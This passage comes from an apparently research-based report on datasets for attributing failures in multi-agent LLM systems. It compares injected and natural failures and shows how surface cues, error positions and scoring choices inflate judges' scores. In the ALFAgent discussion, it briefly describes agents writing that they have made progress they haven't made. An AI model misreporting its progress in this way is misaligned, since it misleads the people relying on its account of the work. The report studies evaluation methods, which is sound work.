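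If the 14 types are about equally common, these values correspond to agreement on roughly 86% and 82% of the logs. If the experts also make independent mistakes, each expert is right about 93% of the time and the program about 89% of the time. That is a good result for a program that can label thousands of logs, and good evidence that the planted errors usually appear in the logs in a form people recognise.

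Agreement between the experts and the program on the types of errors isn't evidence that those errors caused the failures. In the example with the redundant search, all three experts might notice the search and choose the same type as the program, and so agree perfectly on a false label. Only a rerun without the search could show that it did no harm.

The check also covered only the type of error, whereas judges tested on Aegis must name the faulty agents as well. It's unclear how Kong and colleagues compared the single type each expert gave with labels that often contain several. If they counted any type in the label as a match, agreement was easier to achieve. High agreement may also partly reflect how conspicuous the planted errors are, since a judge may be able to spot a conspicuous error without understanding the run.

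### Names that match no agent

A simpler problem is that some Aegis labels contain names that don't match any agent listed as a speaker. Xu and Gao checked the labels of 600 test conversations and found 417 such names, spread over 147 conversations. Of these, 275 differed from a speaker's name only in capitalization or surrounding spaces. The other 142 still had no match after Xu and Gao corrected for those differences.

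A program that blames every listed speaker should find every faulty agent, but it found only 70.2% on the original labels and 89.9% on the corrected ones. These figures imply about 1,400 names, so roughly 10% of them refer to agents that a judge could not identify from the list. Some of these agents may have been in the injection plan without ever speaking, though Xu and Gao don't establish the reason.

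Correcting the formatting alone raised GPT-4.1's micro-F1, which gives partial credit for finding some of the faulty agents, from 50.0% to 67.3%. The share of conversations in which it named exactly the right set of agents rose only from 20.7% to 23.0%.

Scores are also difficult to compare between papers because the public Aegis data has changed since its release. Of the 600 conversations that Xu and Gao used, 107 are missing from the current version. The remaining conversations have new identification numbers, and the original paper doesn't specify which version its scores are based on.

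## Can a judge find injected errors without understanding the run?

A dataset can have a correct label on every log and still be a poor test of fault attribution. In the exhibition log, a judge should find the wrong date at step 3 by comparing Searcher's report with the museum's page. But if the error-injecting program always writes longer messages than the agents do, a judge could find step 3 by picking the longest message. Its perfect score would not show whether it can find the faults in natural failures, which contain no injected messages.

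A feature of this kind is a surface cue. In October 2026, Xu and Gao published an audit of three fault-attribution datasets (Who&When Pro, Aegis and AFTraj). They cite older tests of language understanding that also contained surface cues. In these tests, a program had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, but it could often predict the answer from one of the two sentences alone.

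### The four tests

The audit needs no new labels. It compares judges with very simple predictors, and with themselves on altered logs.

- Input restriction gives a simple predictor only part of each log, such as one step at a time, the step numbers or the agents' names. If the predictor finds the labelled step anyway, a judge can score well without comparing steps. Most of the predictors compute a score s(xₜ, t, T) from the content xₜ of a single step, its position t and the length T of the log, and choose the step with the highest score.
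- Cue following moves the cue and leaves the error where it is. Among the logs where the judge originally chose the step that the cue pointed to, the test measures how often its answer moves with the cue. It also measures the change in accuracy, because moving a cue can confuse a judge without attracting it to the new place.
- Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the logs that the simple predictor gets wrong. If G is the share of all logs that only the judge gets right, and L the share that only the predictor gets right, the judge's lead is G − L.
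- Aggregation recalculates the scores with a different mix of failures or a different measure, to see whether the ranking changes. (On AFTraj, the share of injected failures decides which judge comes first.)

### Reading one step at a time

Two of the eight agent systems in the text half of *Who&When Pro*, ALFAgent and smolagents, record the agent's reasoning at every step. ALFAgent plays text games about household tasks, and smolagents writes and runs code. Together they supply 3,587 of the 6,257 text logs.

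For these two systems, Xu and Gao trained a classifier that uses little more than word counts. It gives every word and pair of words a weight, adds up the weights for each step, and picks the step with the highest total. It scores each step without using the user's task or any other step, and they tested it only on tasks absent from its training data.

| What the classifier reads of each step | ALFAgent, 311 logs | smolagents, 3,276 logs |
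|---|---|---|
| All text | 100% | 91.9% |
| Reasoning only | 100% | 95.2% |
| Everything except the reasoning | 21.2% | 72.1% |

Every ALFAgent log has 30 steps, so picking a step at random would find the error 3.3% of the time. Given the whole log, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, found 58.8% of the errors.

The classifier's largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "can", "keeps", "so" and "now". Predictors that saw only the length and position of the reasoning found at most 28.9% of the ALFAgent errors, so length doesn't explain the classifier's accuracy. In smolagents, about half of the errors are at the last step, but the classifier found 90.8% of the others from the reasoning alone. The smolagents reasoning never contains a formatted block of Python code at the error step, which would be an obvious giveaway, but accuracy rose slightly (to 96.2%) when Xu and Gao removed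 all code from the reasoning.

#### A trace of the injection, or a plainly stated mistake?

The audit's most important limit is that these words may be part of the mistake itself. In one ALFAgent log, the agent must put a cellphone in a desk. At the labelled step, it reasons that a CD will do just as well, because both are small portable media gadgets, and decides to pick one up. A careful reader could spot this mistake without seeing any other step, so a classifier that finds it may be using legitimate evidence.

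Another log is harder to explain this way. The agent notes that a book isn't in the drawer and that it should keep looking. In the next step, it declares that the book "has been accounted for" and goes to the sofa to put it down. Nobody could know from that second step alone that the claim is false, yet the classifier picks it. The classifier may have learned how a language model writes when instructed to make a mistake. It may also have learned that agents often write "already" and "now" when they claim progress they haven't made, which they could also do in natural failures.

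In some logs, the injection has clearly left a trace. Of the ALFAgent logs, 53 are labelled as looping behaviour, and in 46 of these the reasoning at the labelled step begins with the words "Repetitive loop". In the other seven, the error is at step 1, before the agent has done anything it could repeat, and the reasoning begins "No prior actions to repeat". That reads like a reply to the injected instruction rather than reasoning about the task. But when Xu and Gao deleted these and similar phrases from all the logs and retrained the classifier, it still found 98.4% of the errors, so for most of the dataset it remains unclear whether the classifier detects the injection or the mistake. One test would be to inject a harmless instruction at the same step. If the classifier still picked that step, it would be detecting the injection rather than the mistake.

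A small trained classifier can outscore a prompted judge on natural failures too, so the gap to GPT-4.1 isn't suspicious in itself. Zheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal states of small language models. On CaptainAgent logs from Who&When, the classifiers found 37% to 48% of the labelled steps, compared with 6% to 24% when the same models answered in words. However, a model's internal state at each step also reflects earlier steps, whereas the ALFAgent classifier got a perfect score using only the words of a single step.

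### Judges trained on the labels

ALFAgent has a second cue that certainly comes from the injection. In 310 of the 311 logs, the recorded reasoning continues through the labelled step and then stops. After planting the error, the program resumes the run, and in ALFAgent the resumed steps contain no reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning, regardless of its content, is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

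To test whether judges use this cue, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a sentence of reasoning for each of the 6,540 empty fields after the errors. They didn't tell the model which step was labelled, and its sentences contain no words such as "wrong" or "fail". In the altered logs, the reasoning continues to step 30, but the error stays at its original step. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned two open models on the original ALFAgent labels, twice each, and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data.

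| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning added after the error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% | −4.5 |
| Word-count classifier | 100% | 91.0% | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% | −35.7 and −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% | −97.7 and −99.0 |

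(The changes come from unrounded figures.)

The untrained judges seem to use the content of the reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had given 361 correct answers at the point where the reasoning stopped, and none of these answers moved to step 30. When Xu and Gao removed all the reasoning, both models' scores fell to 15.1%. Rewording the reasoning at the labelled step made no detectable difference to either model. So their scores of just under 60% are probably a fair measure of how well they find these errors.

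The fine-tuned judges seem to rely on where the reasoning stops. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, found 5.5% of the errors before fine-tuning and nearly all of them afterwards, but almost none once the reasoning continued past the error. The added sentences may have misled it a little, but they lowered the score of the word-count classifier, which can't see where the reasoning stops, by only nine points. In a further control, adding one generic sentence to every step after the error lowered the fine-tuned judges' scores by between 1 and 59 points. Adding it to every step before the error, which leaves the stopping point in place, did not lower the scores of the two models tested.

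Few of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to step 30 (at most 26 of 310 in any run), so the follow rate alone would not have shown that the judges depended on the cue. Most of the answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B lost moved to step 29 instead.

A judge that relies on this cue would look the same on a leaderboard as one that checks every step against the others. But the result comes from only 5% of the text logs and from two models trained on a single system. A judge trained on a mixture of systems would be less likely to learn this rule, because in smolagents the reasoning nearly always continues to the end of the log.

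### Where injected errors fall

A predictor can also score well by always choosing the same position. For each system in *Who&When Pro*, Xu and Gao tested a rule that ignores the text and picks one fixed position near the end. The last two systems in the table answer questions about videos.

| System | Logs | Position chosen | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat | 920 | Last | 78.8% |
| Magentic-One | 811 | Last | 56.0% |
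| smolagents | 3,276 | Last | 52.1% |
| Debate | 445 | Last | 45.8% |
| MacNet | 261 | Second to last | 41.8% |
| MetaGPT | 81 | Second to last | 17.3% |
| ALFAgent | 311 | Second to last | 0.6% |
| DyLAN | 152 | Last | 0% |
| DeepVideoDiscovery | 168 | Last | 73.2% |
| EVA | 748 | Last | 53.5% |

The rule is right on 51.4% of all the text logs. Short logs explain only part of this. The average smolagents error has 2.4 steps before it and 1.1 after it. The filter that keeps only failed runs probably also contributes, since it favours late errors.

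On the video logs, the rule of always choosing the last step is more accurate than GPT-4.1, by 63.3% to 59.8% averaged over the two systems. In DeepVideoDiscovery, GPT-4.1 finds 27 of the 45 errors that the rule misses, a residual accuracy of 60%. But that figure leaves out the 39 errors that the rule gets right and GPT-4.1 misses, so overall GPT-4.1 trails the rule by (39 − 27)/168, or 7.1 percentage points. In EVA, every error is at one of the last two steps. GPT-4.1 chose the last step in 744 of 748 logs and found only two of the 348 errors at the second-to-last step. A newer judge might do better, but Xu and Gao tested only GPT-4.1 on video.

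Natural errors fall in different places from injected ones. Feng and colleagues found that the decisive errors in Who&When are heavily concentrated early in the logs. Human annotators marked the earliest correctable mistake, a rule that favours early steps, so some of the difference may come from the labels rather than the agents.

The difference matters because judges also tend to favour certain positions in a log. When GPT-4.1 was wrong about an ALFAgent log, it named a step after the error in 87 of 128 cases, typically about eight steps too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call the likely reason downstream contamination. A plausible but wrong input to a tool may lead to error messages and failed retries, and the last retry then looks worse than the step that caused it. A judge that favours late steps scores lower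 on Who&When, where the errors come early, but higher on EVA, where a guess at the end can't be far off.

Feng and colleagues show how much an error's position can contribute to a result. They injected errors at random steps of runs on maths problems, then selected some of the failures to make one set with mostly early errors and another with mostly late ones. Their conformal method cuts off either the end or the beginning of the log and returns a stretch that should contain the error. On MacNet runs at 80% coverage, cutting off the end removed 71% of the steps in the early set and 20% in the late set. Cutting off the beginning removed 24% in the early set and 60% in the late set.

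The judge behind these figures, GPT-4o-mini, did no better than chance at naming the exact step. A fine-tuned judge named it in 73% of logs, but with that judge, cutting off the end removed only 63% of the steps on the early set, and cutting off the beginning again removed 60% on the late set. The better judge did help a version of the method that may keep scattered steps, which removed 82% of the steps on the early set, up from 24%. For the one-sided cuts, knowing which end of the log to discard mattered more than having a good judge.

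### Blaming every agent

Aegis labels contain a set of agents and no step, so position can't help there. The scores depend instead on how much credit a judge gets for a partly correct set. Micro-F1, one of the measures that Kong and colleagues use, pools the answers for all logs:

micro-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of faulty agents the judge blames, FP is the number of agents it blames wrongly, and FN is the number of faulty agents it misses. Exact-set accuracy is the share of logs for which the judge names all the faulty agents and no others.

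Suppose the exhibition system fails three times. A careful judge gets two of the logs exactly right, and a simple rule blames all three agents every time.

| | Agents at fault | Careful judge | Blaming everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log 1 | Searcher | Searcher | All three |
| Log 2 | Searcher, Checker | Searcher, Checker | All three |
| Log 3 | Calculator, Checker | Searcher | All three |
| TP, FP, FN | – | 3, 1, 2 | 5, 4, 0 |
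| Micro-F1 | – | 67% | 71% |
| Exact sets | – | 67% | 0% |

The rule wins on micro-F1 because it never misses a faulty agent, although it gives a developer no help at all.

Xu and Gao found nearly the same thing in 600 Aegis logs. Blaming every listed speaker scored 49.2% on micro-F1 and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. On exact sets, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Kong and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the scores for the different agent names. On that measure, the rule scored 18.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 15.3%. After Xu and Gao corrected the formatting of agents' names, GPT-4.1 led by 4.3 points on micro-F1 and by 19.5 on exact sets.

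Under exact-set scoring, a judge that names only the agent whose mistake ruined the run gets no credit if the label also lists an agent whose planted error did no harm. GPT-4.1's 20.7% may therefore understate how well it finds the causes of failure.

Kong and colleagues compared their judges with random answers, which score 4.5% on micro-F1 for agents. Eight large general-purpose models scored 37% to 42%, which is well above random but looks poor compared with a rule that blames every agent. The comparison with that rule is only approximate because the public data has changed since then. Kong and colleagues' best fine-tuned model scored 76.5%, far more than the rule could explain. But the predictors that Xu and Gao ran on Aegis used only the agents' names, so their results don't rule out that the wording of the corrupted messages helped the model.

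### Do the Aegis logs resemble natural ones?

Kong and colleagues argue that their logs are realistic because a language model represents them much as it represents natural ones. To compare the Aegis test set with Who&When and MAST, they removed formatting details such as timestamps and file paths, then turned each log into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

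The centre of the Aegis logs was 0.521 from the centre of one natural dataset and 0.398 from the centre of the other. The centres of the two natural datasets were 0.490 apart. By this measure, Aegis is about as far from the natural datasets as they are from each other.

They also calculated a silhouette score for the division into synthetic and natural logs. If a is a log's average distance to logs of its own kind and b its average distance to logs of the other kind, its score is

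(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the two kinds form separate clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average was 0.11. A log with that score might be at a distance of 0.80 from its own kind and 0.90 from the other.

These results are reasonable evidence that the Aegis logs cover similar subjects in similar language. They don't rule out surface cues, partly because an average distance can hide a small but perfectly reliable difference. Suppose each log's embedding has 384 numbers, where the first 383 are +1 or −1 at random and the last is always +1 for synthetic logs and −1 for natural ones. The average squared distance is 766 between logs of the same kind and 770 between logs of different kinds. The silhouette score is therefore about 0.003, which suggests almost complete overlap, but a program that reads only the last number can tell the two kinds apart every time.

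A trained judge can use differences that barely show up in a general measure of similarity. Jin and colleagues found a real case of this among the steps of a log. The decisive step lay close to the other steps of the same run, and silhouette scores were low, both in the embeddings they tested and in the last layer of a language model's internal states. Yet their method, ReCast, which is trained on internal states from several layers, found the decisive step more often than any other method they tested.

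Another limitation is that Kong and colleagues compared whole synthetic logs with whole natural logs, whereas a judge can guess the label from a cue that distinguishes one agent or step from the others in the same log. If 29 steps of a log are genuine and one contains a telltale word, the log as a whole will look natural and the label will still be easy to guess. The comparison also used cleaned text, which the judges don't receive, so a judge can still learn any formatting details that would have separated the datasets.

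Their training results suggest that such patterns exist. The longer they fine-tuned a model on Aegis, the better it did on the Aegis test set, but its score on Who&When peaked after two passes through the training data and then fell. They attribute the decline to overfitting to the "specific stylistic patterns" of the synthetic logs, and they trained their final models for only two passes.

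## Do results on injected failures hold for natural ones?

Injected failures can be useful for training judges or for comparing them, and a dataset that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. Training on injected failures is useful if it makes judges better at attributing natural ones. Scores on injected failures can be much too high and still be useful for comparing judges, as long as the judge that does best on them also does best on natural failures.

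### Training on Aegis

Kong and colleagues trained small open models on the injected failures in Aegis, then tested them on 600 other Aegis logs and on the natural failures in Who&When. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the correct label. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for each agent or error type it gets right. The table gives micro-F1 for naming the faulty agents, before and after training.

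| Model | Training | Aegis test | Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 27.6% → 60.0% | 40.9% → 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 27.6% → 35.4% | 40.9% → 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuning | 35.8% → 76.5% | 49.9% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reinforcement learning | 35.8% → 49.7% | 49.9% → 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 21.3% → 64.8% | 27.8% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 21.3% → 45.9% | 27.8% → 50.9% |
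| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | Reinforcement learning | 34.6% → 36.1% | 37.9% → 53.1% |

Fine-tuning added 32 to 43 points on the Aegis test but only 1 to 18 on Who&When. All three models trained both ways scored higher on Aegis with fine-tuning but higher on Who&When with reinforcement learning, so a developer who relied on the Aegis scores would have chosen the wrong method. The Aegis test also exaggerates the trained models' advantage over larger ones. The fine-tuned 14B model scored almost twice as high on Aegis as the best untrained model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (42.0%), but scored lower than Gemini on Who&When, where Gemini got 55.6%.

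Some of the gains on Who&When may be due to chance. Each label names one agent, so micro-F1 equals accuracy for a judge that also names one agent per log. On 184 logs, a gain of more than 14 points is significant no matter how many answers change. A gain of about 8 points is significant if training changes whether the judge is right on 30% of the logs. Only Qwen3-8B clearly passes the 14-point threshold. The 14B model's gains of 1.3 and 4.6 points could be noise, but all seven scores rose, so training on Aegis probably helps a little in general. Kong and colleagues call this strong generalization, which describes Qwen3-8B's results much better than the 14B model's.

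The weak transfer from fine-tuning may have a cause other than the injection. Most Aegis labels list more than one planted error, so a judge trained on them may learn to blame several agents. If it names two agents for every Who&When log and one of them is always right, its micro-F1 is only 2/(2 + 1) = 67%.

The two datasets also contain different mixes of systems. Magentic-One produced almost a third of the Who&When logs but less than 5% of those in Aegis. On the Aegis logs from Magentic-One and SmolAgents, the 14B model did slightly worse after fine-tuning. Those failures were injected too, so part of the problem is probably that the model learned patterns suited to the other four frameworks.

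The results for types of error are less informative. Kong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each written explanation in Who&When to one of the 14 MAST types. Fine-tuning raised the 14B model's score for naming these types from 1.6% to 9.9%, which is about the same as the 8.7% from random guessing. If Gemini assigned some types wrongly, a judge would also lose points for naming the correct type in those cases.

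Kong and colleagues used Who&When to decide when to stop fine-tuning, so it wasn't a fully independent test. The published scores may therefore be slightly higher than those the same models would get on new natural failures.

### Other judges trained on synthetic logs

AgenTracer-8B improved much more on natural failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared it with its base model, Qwen3-8B, on five sets of logs. The table gives exact-step accuracy when the judge does not see the correct answer to the task.

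| Logs | Qwen3-8B | AgenTracer-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer's own test, coding | 1.2% | 18.9% |
| AgenTracer's own test, maths | 13.0% | 57.6% |
| AgenTracer's own test, general assistance | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | 5.6% | 37.3% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 3.5% | 20.7% |

The gains of 32 and 17 points on Who&When are close to those on the dataset's own test logs, even though neither CaptainAgent nor Magentic-One was among the systems used for training. However, Qwen3-8B's accuracy before training was unusually low. Random guessing finds the right step in at least 12% of CaptainAgent logs, so the model may have been misnumbering steps or answering in the wrong format. Some of the improvement may have come from fixing that, and training a second copy on the same logs with shuffled labels would show how much. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no special training, scored 38.8%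 and 19.0%, about the same as AgenTracer-8B.

It is also unclear how much the injected failures contributed, because the training set includes natural failures too. Training one model on each kind, with equal numbers of logs, would separate the two effects. Jin and colleagues say the finished judge is not publicly available, so other researchers can't easily examine it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether AgenTracer-8B's explanations help agents that failed without injected errors. After each failed run, they gave the system the model's explanation to use in its next attempt, for three rounds. The gains ranged from 4.8 points for the multi-agent system OWL on GAIA to 14.2 points for another, MaAS, on maths problems. Extra attempts alone don't explain these gains, because two general self-criticism methods using GPT-4.1 did worse over the same number of rounds. One of them, CRITIC,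 lowered MaAS's GAIA score by 5.5 points. But feedback can help without identifying the step that caused the failure, for instance by reminding agents to check their sources, so the experiment is better evidence that the explanations are useful than that they attribute failures correctly.

StepFinder's results allow a rough comparison between synthetic and natural training logs. Zhu and colleagues trained it on model-written logs, and it found 23.0% of the labelled steps in the Magentic-One logs. Jin and colleagues retrained it on 1,496 natural failures, most of them labelled by a vote of three language models, and it found 19.0%. The difference is only about two logs out of 58, and Zhu and colleagues' figure is for the configuration that did best on those same logs. The comparison gives no sign that synthetic logs are much worse, though it can't establish that they are better.

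There are probably too few human-labelled logs for training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one half of Who&When and tested it on the other. The model's exact-step accuracy stayed at 3.5% on the Magentic-One logs and fell from 19.1% to 18.9% on the CaptainAgent logs.

### CORRECT and CoEvo-RSI

Yu and colleagues' method, CORRECT, needs no training. A language model condenses each labelled failure into a short description of the error, its circumstances, and questions that would reveal it. When a new run fails, CORRECT finds the most similar descriptions and adds them to the judge's prompt. With GPT-5 as the judge, exact-step accuracy rose from 8.6% to 17.2% on the Magentic-One logs and from 18.3% to 38.1% on the CaptainAgent logs.

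These gains don't show that synthetic failures help with natural ones, because the descriptions came from other human-labelled logs in Who&When. Yu and colleagues ran two other experiments that also transfer knowledge from natural failures. One used descriptions from half of Who&When on the other half, and the other started with Who&When descriptions to diagnose synthetic failures. The relevant test would use descriptions from CORRECT-Error, their synthetic dataset, to diagnose Who&When failures.

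Part of the gain also comes from the longer prompt. When Yu and colleagues supplied five descriptions chosen at random, GPT-5 still improved from 8.6% to 12.1% on the Magentic-One logs.

CORRECT seems to find useful places to intervene in natural failures. Restarting Magentic-One runs from the steps it identified led to success in 20% of cases, compared with 10% for random steps. If Yu and colleagues restarted all 58 runs, the difference is about six successes, which is encouraging but could be partly luck.

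*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent judge. Its method, CoEvo-RSI, repeatedly revises the program around a small model, including its prompts and tools, and then fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs. For fault attribution, the training logs came from the AgenTracer dataset, CORRECT-Error and AFTraj. The resulting judge, based on Qwen3.5-9B, beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14.2 points at naming the right agent on TraceElephant's natural failures. Su and colleagues changed the program and the model together, so we can't credit the lead to the training logs alone.

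### Injected and natural failures in AFTraj

AFTraj's official test has 108 injected and 55 natural failures, which allows a direct comparison of how judges rank on each kind. A judge reads each log one turn at a time and decides after every turn whether an error has occurred. Only the first error it reports counts, and it must identify the labelled turn.

Xu and Gao compared six judges: four language models without special training and two simple classifiers that they trained on AFTraj logs from other tasks. The word classifier uses only the words of the current turn, while Probe uses the internal state of Qwen3-8B after the model has processed everything up to that point.

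| Judge | Injected (108) | Natural (55) | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.9% | 50.9% | 35.0% |

The ranking of methods on natural failures is almost the reverse of their ranking on injected ones. The two trained classifiers rank highest on injected failures and lowest on natural ones, while Qwen3-8B rises from fifth to first.

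The overall tie between GPT-4.1 and the word classifier depends entirely on the mix. The word classifier finds 71 injected errors and 11 natural ones, and GPT-4.1 finds 52 and 30, so both get 82 right. If w is the share of injected failures, the word classifier's lead in percentage points is

17.6w − 34.5(1 − w).

This is zero when w is 66.3%, exactly the share in the test (108/163). GPT-4.1 would lead by 8.5 points if half the failures were injected, and the word classifier would lead by about 7 points if 80% were. Probe's narrow lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro would also disappear if the share of injected failures fell below 63.0%, although the 95% interval for that threshold is wide, from 38% to 92%.

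#### How much of the reversal comes from the tasks?

All 37 coding failures in the test are injected, while most failures on general assistant tasks are natural. A judge that is good at coding failures will therefore appear to be good at injected failures, even if injection isn't the reason it does well.

The general assistant tasks are the best place to check this because they include both injected failures (22) and natural ones (46). The word classifier finds 8 of the injected errors and 11 of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 finds 9 injected and 25 natural, so it leads on both kinds and the reversal disappears. With only 22 injected failures, the word classifier could still be somewhat better on them, but the comparison suggests the type of task accounts for much of the difference in the full test.

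The result for natural failures is better supported. On the 46 natural failures in general assistant tasks, Qwen3-8B beats the word classifier by 34.8 points (95% interval 14 to 55) and Probe by 21.7 (5 to 39). The comparison may still be unfair, because the classifiers were trained on 421 injected failures but only 217 natural ones.

According to Jin and colleagues, several language models proposed and verified the natural labels, so a language-model judge may agree with a wrong label because it makes the same mistake as those models.

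A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that injected and natural failures differ. Xu and Gao took 468 failures on general assistant tasks from the whole AFTraj dataset and trained classifiers on each kind separately. One classifier used the words of a turn, while the other used only the turn's role, position and length, the length of the log, and whether the turn contained markers for a thought or an action.

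| Classifier | Injected (148) | Natural (320) |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the turn | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Structure of the turn | 44.6% | 63.1% |

Reading the words helped only with injected failures, so the wording does seem to give injected errors away even within one type of task. But the structure classifier found 63.1% of the labelled natural errors without reading what the agents wrote about the task. Natural failures can therefore also have labels that are easy to predict, either because agents tend to fail in similar places or because the models that chose the labels favour certain turns. (These scores aren't comparable with those from the official test, because here the classifiers choose one turn after reading the whole log.)

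### The same methods on several datasets

Jin and colleagues tested a larger group of methods on both injected and natural failures. One is *ASCon* (2026), a small trained model that combines information about steps with information about how agents interact. Another is MASPrism, which needs no training. It looks for steps that a language model assigns low probability, then traces them back to a cause using the model's attention, a measure of which earlier text the model relies on.

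The table gives exact-step accuracy. Who&When Pro contains only injected failures, and the last two columns contain only natural ones.

| Method | Who&When Pro | AFTraj | Who&When, CaptainAgent | Who&When, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCast | 91.4% | 84.0% | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| ASCon | 82.7% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 21.8% |
| StepFinder | 69.8% | 73.8% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Step-by-step, GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6% | 54.4% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
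| All-at-once, GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.3% | 19.0% | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| MASPrism | 10.9% | 22.1% | 33.9% | 5.2% |
| Random step | 25.7% | 11.5% | 16.4% | 5.8% |

The three trained methods, ReCast, ASCon and StepFinder, rank in the same order on every dataset, including the two parts of TraceElephant that Jin and colleagues used, so tests on injected failures would have been a good way to choose among them. The same tests would have been a poor guide to choosing between a trained method and a prompt, because ASCon and StepFinder easily beat the step-by-step prompt on Who&When Pro but lose to it on the CaptainAgent logs.

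That reversal has at least two possible causes, the injection of errors and the advantage of training on familiar data. To test on Who&When Pro and AFTraj, Jin and colleagues trained these methods on other logs from the same dataset, so the methods could learn how its errors were made. To test on Who&When, they trained the methods on newly collected natural failures with labels from a different procedure. Training on Who&When Pro and testing on Who&When, or the reverse, would help separate the two causes.

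Methods that need no training avoid this problem. Jin and colleagues ran the step-by-step and all-at-once prompts with three language models each. Step-by-step was better with every model on all six sets of logs, but its average advantage was 35 points on the injected failures in Who&When Pro and only 6 to 15 on the four natural sets. The injected failures therefore gave the correct ranking of the two prompts but greatly exaggerated the difference between them.

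Adding MASPrism to these six combinations gives seven untrained methods to rank. Their rank correlation between two sets of logs is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Between Who&When Pro and the CaptainAgent logs, Σd² is 50, so ρ is only 0.11. With the other three natural sets, it is between 0.75 and 0.89.

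MASPrism causes most of the disagreement on the CaptainAgent logs, and without it the correlation rises to 0.77. It ranks first of the seven on those logs but last on Who&When Pro, where it does well below random guessing. This is probably partly because MASPrism traces problems back to earlier steps, whereas about half of the errors in Who&When Pro are at or near the end. The high correlations overstate how well rankings carry over, because they mainly reflect the success of a single prompt with three models.

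The position of errors can change which version of a method works best, as it did for Feng and colleagues' conformal method. A developer could partly correct for this by choosing injected failures whose errors occur at positions similar to those in natural failures.

### Artificial bugs in ordinary software

Software engineers face the same question because they often test their tools on mutants, which are copies of a program with a small artificial bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus sign. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code each set ran. For 73% of the real bugs, tests that caught the bug also caught more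 mutants than tests that missed it.

That result supports using artificial bugs to measure whether tests detect problems. Fault attribution is closer to fault localisation, in which a program ranks lines of code by how likely they are to contain a known bug, and the evidence there is much less favourable to artificial bugs. *Evaluating and Improving Fault Localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) re-examined ten published claims that one localisation method was better than another. On 2,995 artificial bugs, seven of the ten held up as statistically significant. On 310 real bugs from the same six programs, none did, because each result either went the other way or was too small to matter.

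The smaller number of real bugs makes the margins of error about three times as wide, but this can't explain why some results reversed. Differences between programs can't explain it either, because both kinds of bug came from the same programs. The study is therefore stronger evidence than AFTraj that rankings on artificial errors can be wrong.

One group of methods, which make small changes to the code and observe how the test results change, did well on artificial bugs and poorly on real ones. An artificial bug made by a small change is often easy to undo with another, which probably gave these methods an advantage. A similar problem could arise in fault attribution if the same language model both wrote the injected errors and judged the logs.

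The comparison with software is limited because a language model can inject a plausible misunderstanding of a source, which is much closer to a natural mistake than a changed plus sign is. The software results are a good reason to check rankings on natural failures, but we can't use them to predict how often rankings for agent failures will change.

#### Faults injected into microservices

Large online services often consist of many small programs, or microservices, that call one another. When the whole service slows down or fails, engineers must find the microservice responsible, much as developers of multi-agent systems must find the agent at fault. Researchers usually test automatic methods for finding it by deliberately overloading or disconnecting one microservice.

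*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules matched or beat elaborate methods on four widely used datasets of injected faults. The faults often caused such obvious symptoms in the faulty microservice that there was little need to trace how the problem had spread.

They then built a harder dataset by injecting 9,152 faults and keeping the 1,430 that noticeably affected users. On this dataset, 11 published methods ranked the right cause first in 21% of cases on average, and the best did so in 37%. The low scores show that injected faults can be hard to diagnose. But every fault in the new dataset was injected too, so the study can't show whether the methods would rank the same on natural outages.

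## How should a synthetic failure dataset be checked and reported?

Dataset makers can catch many of these problems themselves before anyone trains or tests a judge on their logs. For CatchBench, Zhao and colleagues set five conditions that injected data must meet before they will treat the results as evidence:

1. The injected fault belongs to a type already documented in real agents.
2. No simple program that knows only how the data were made can find the fault.
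3. Runs with and without an injection remain similar overall.
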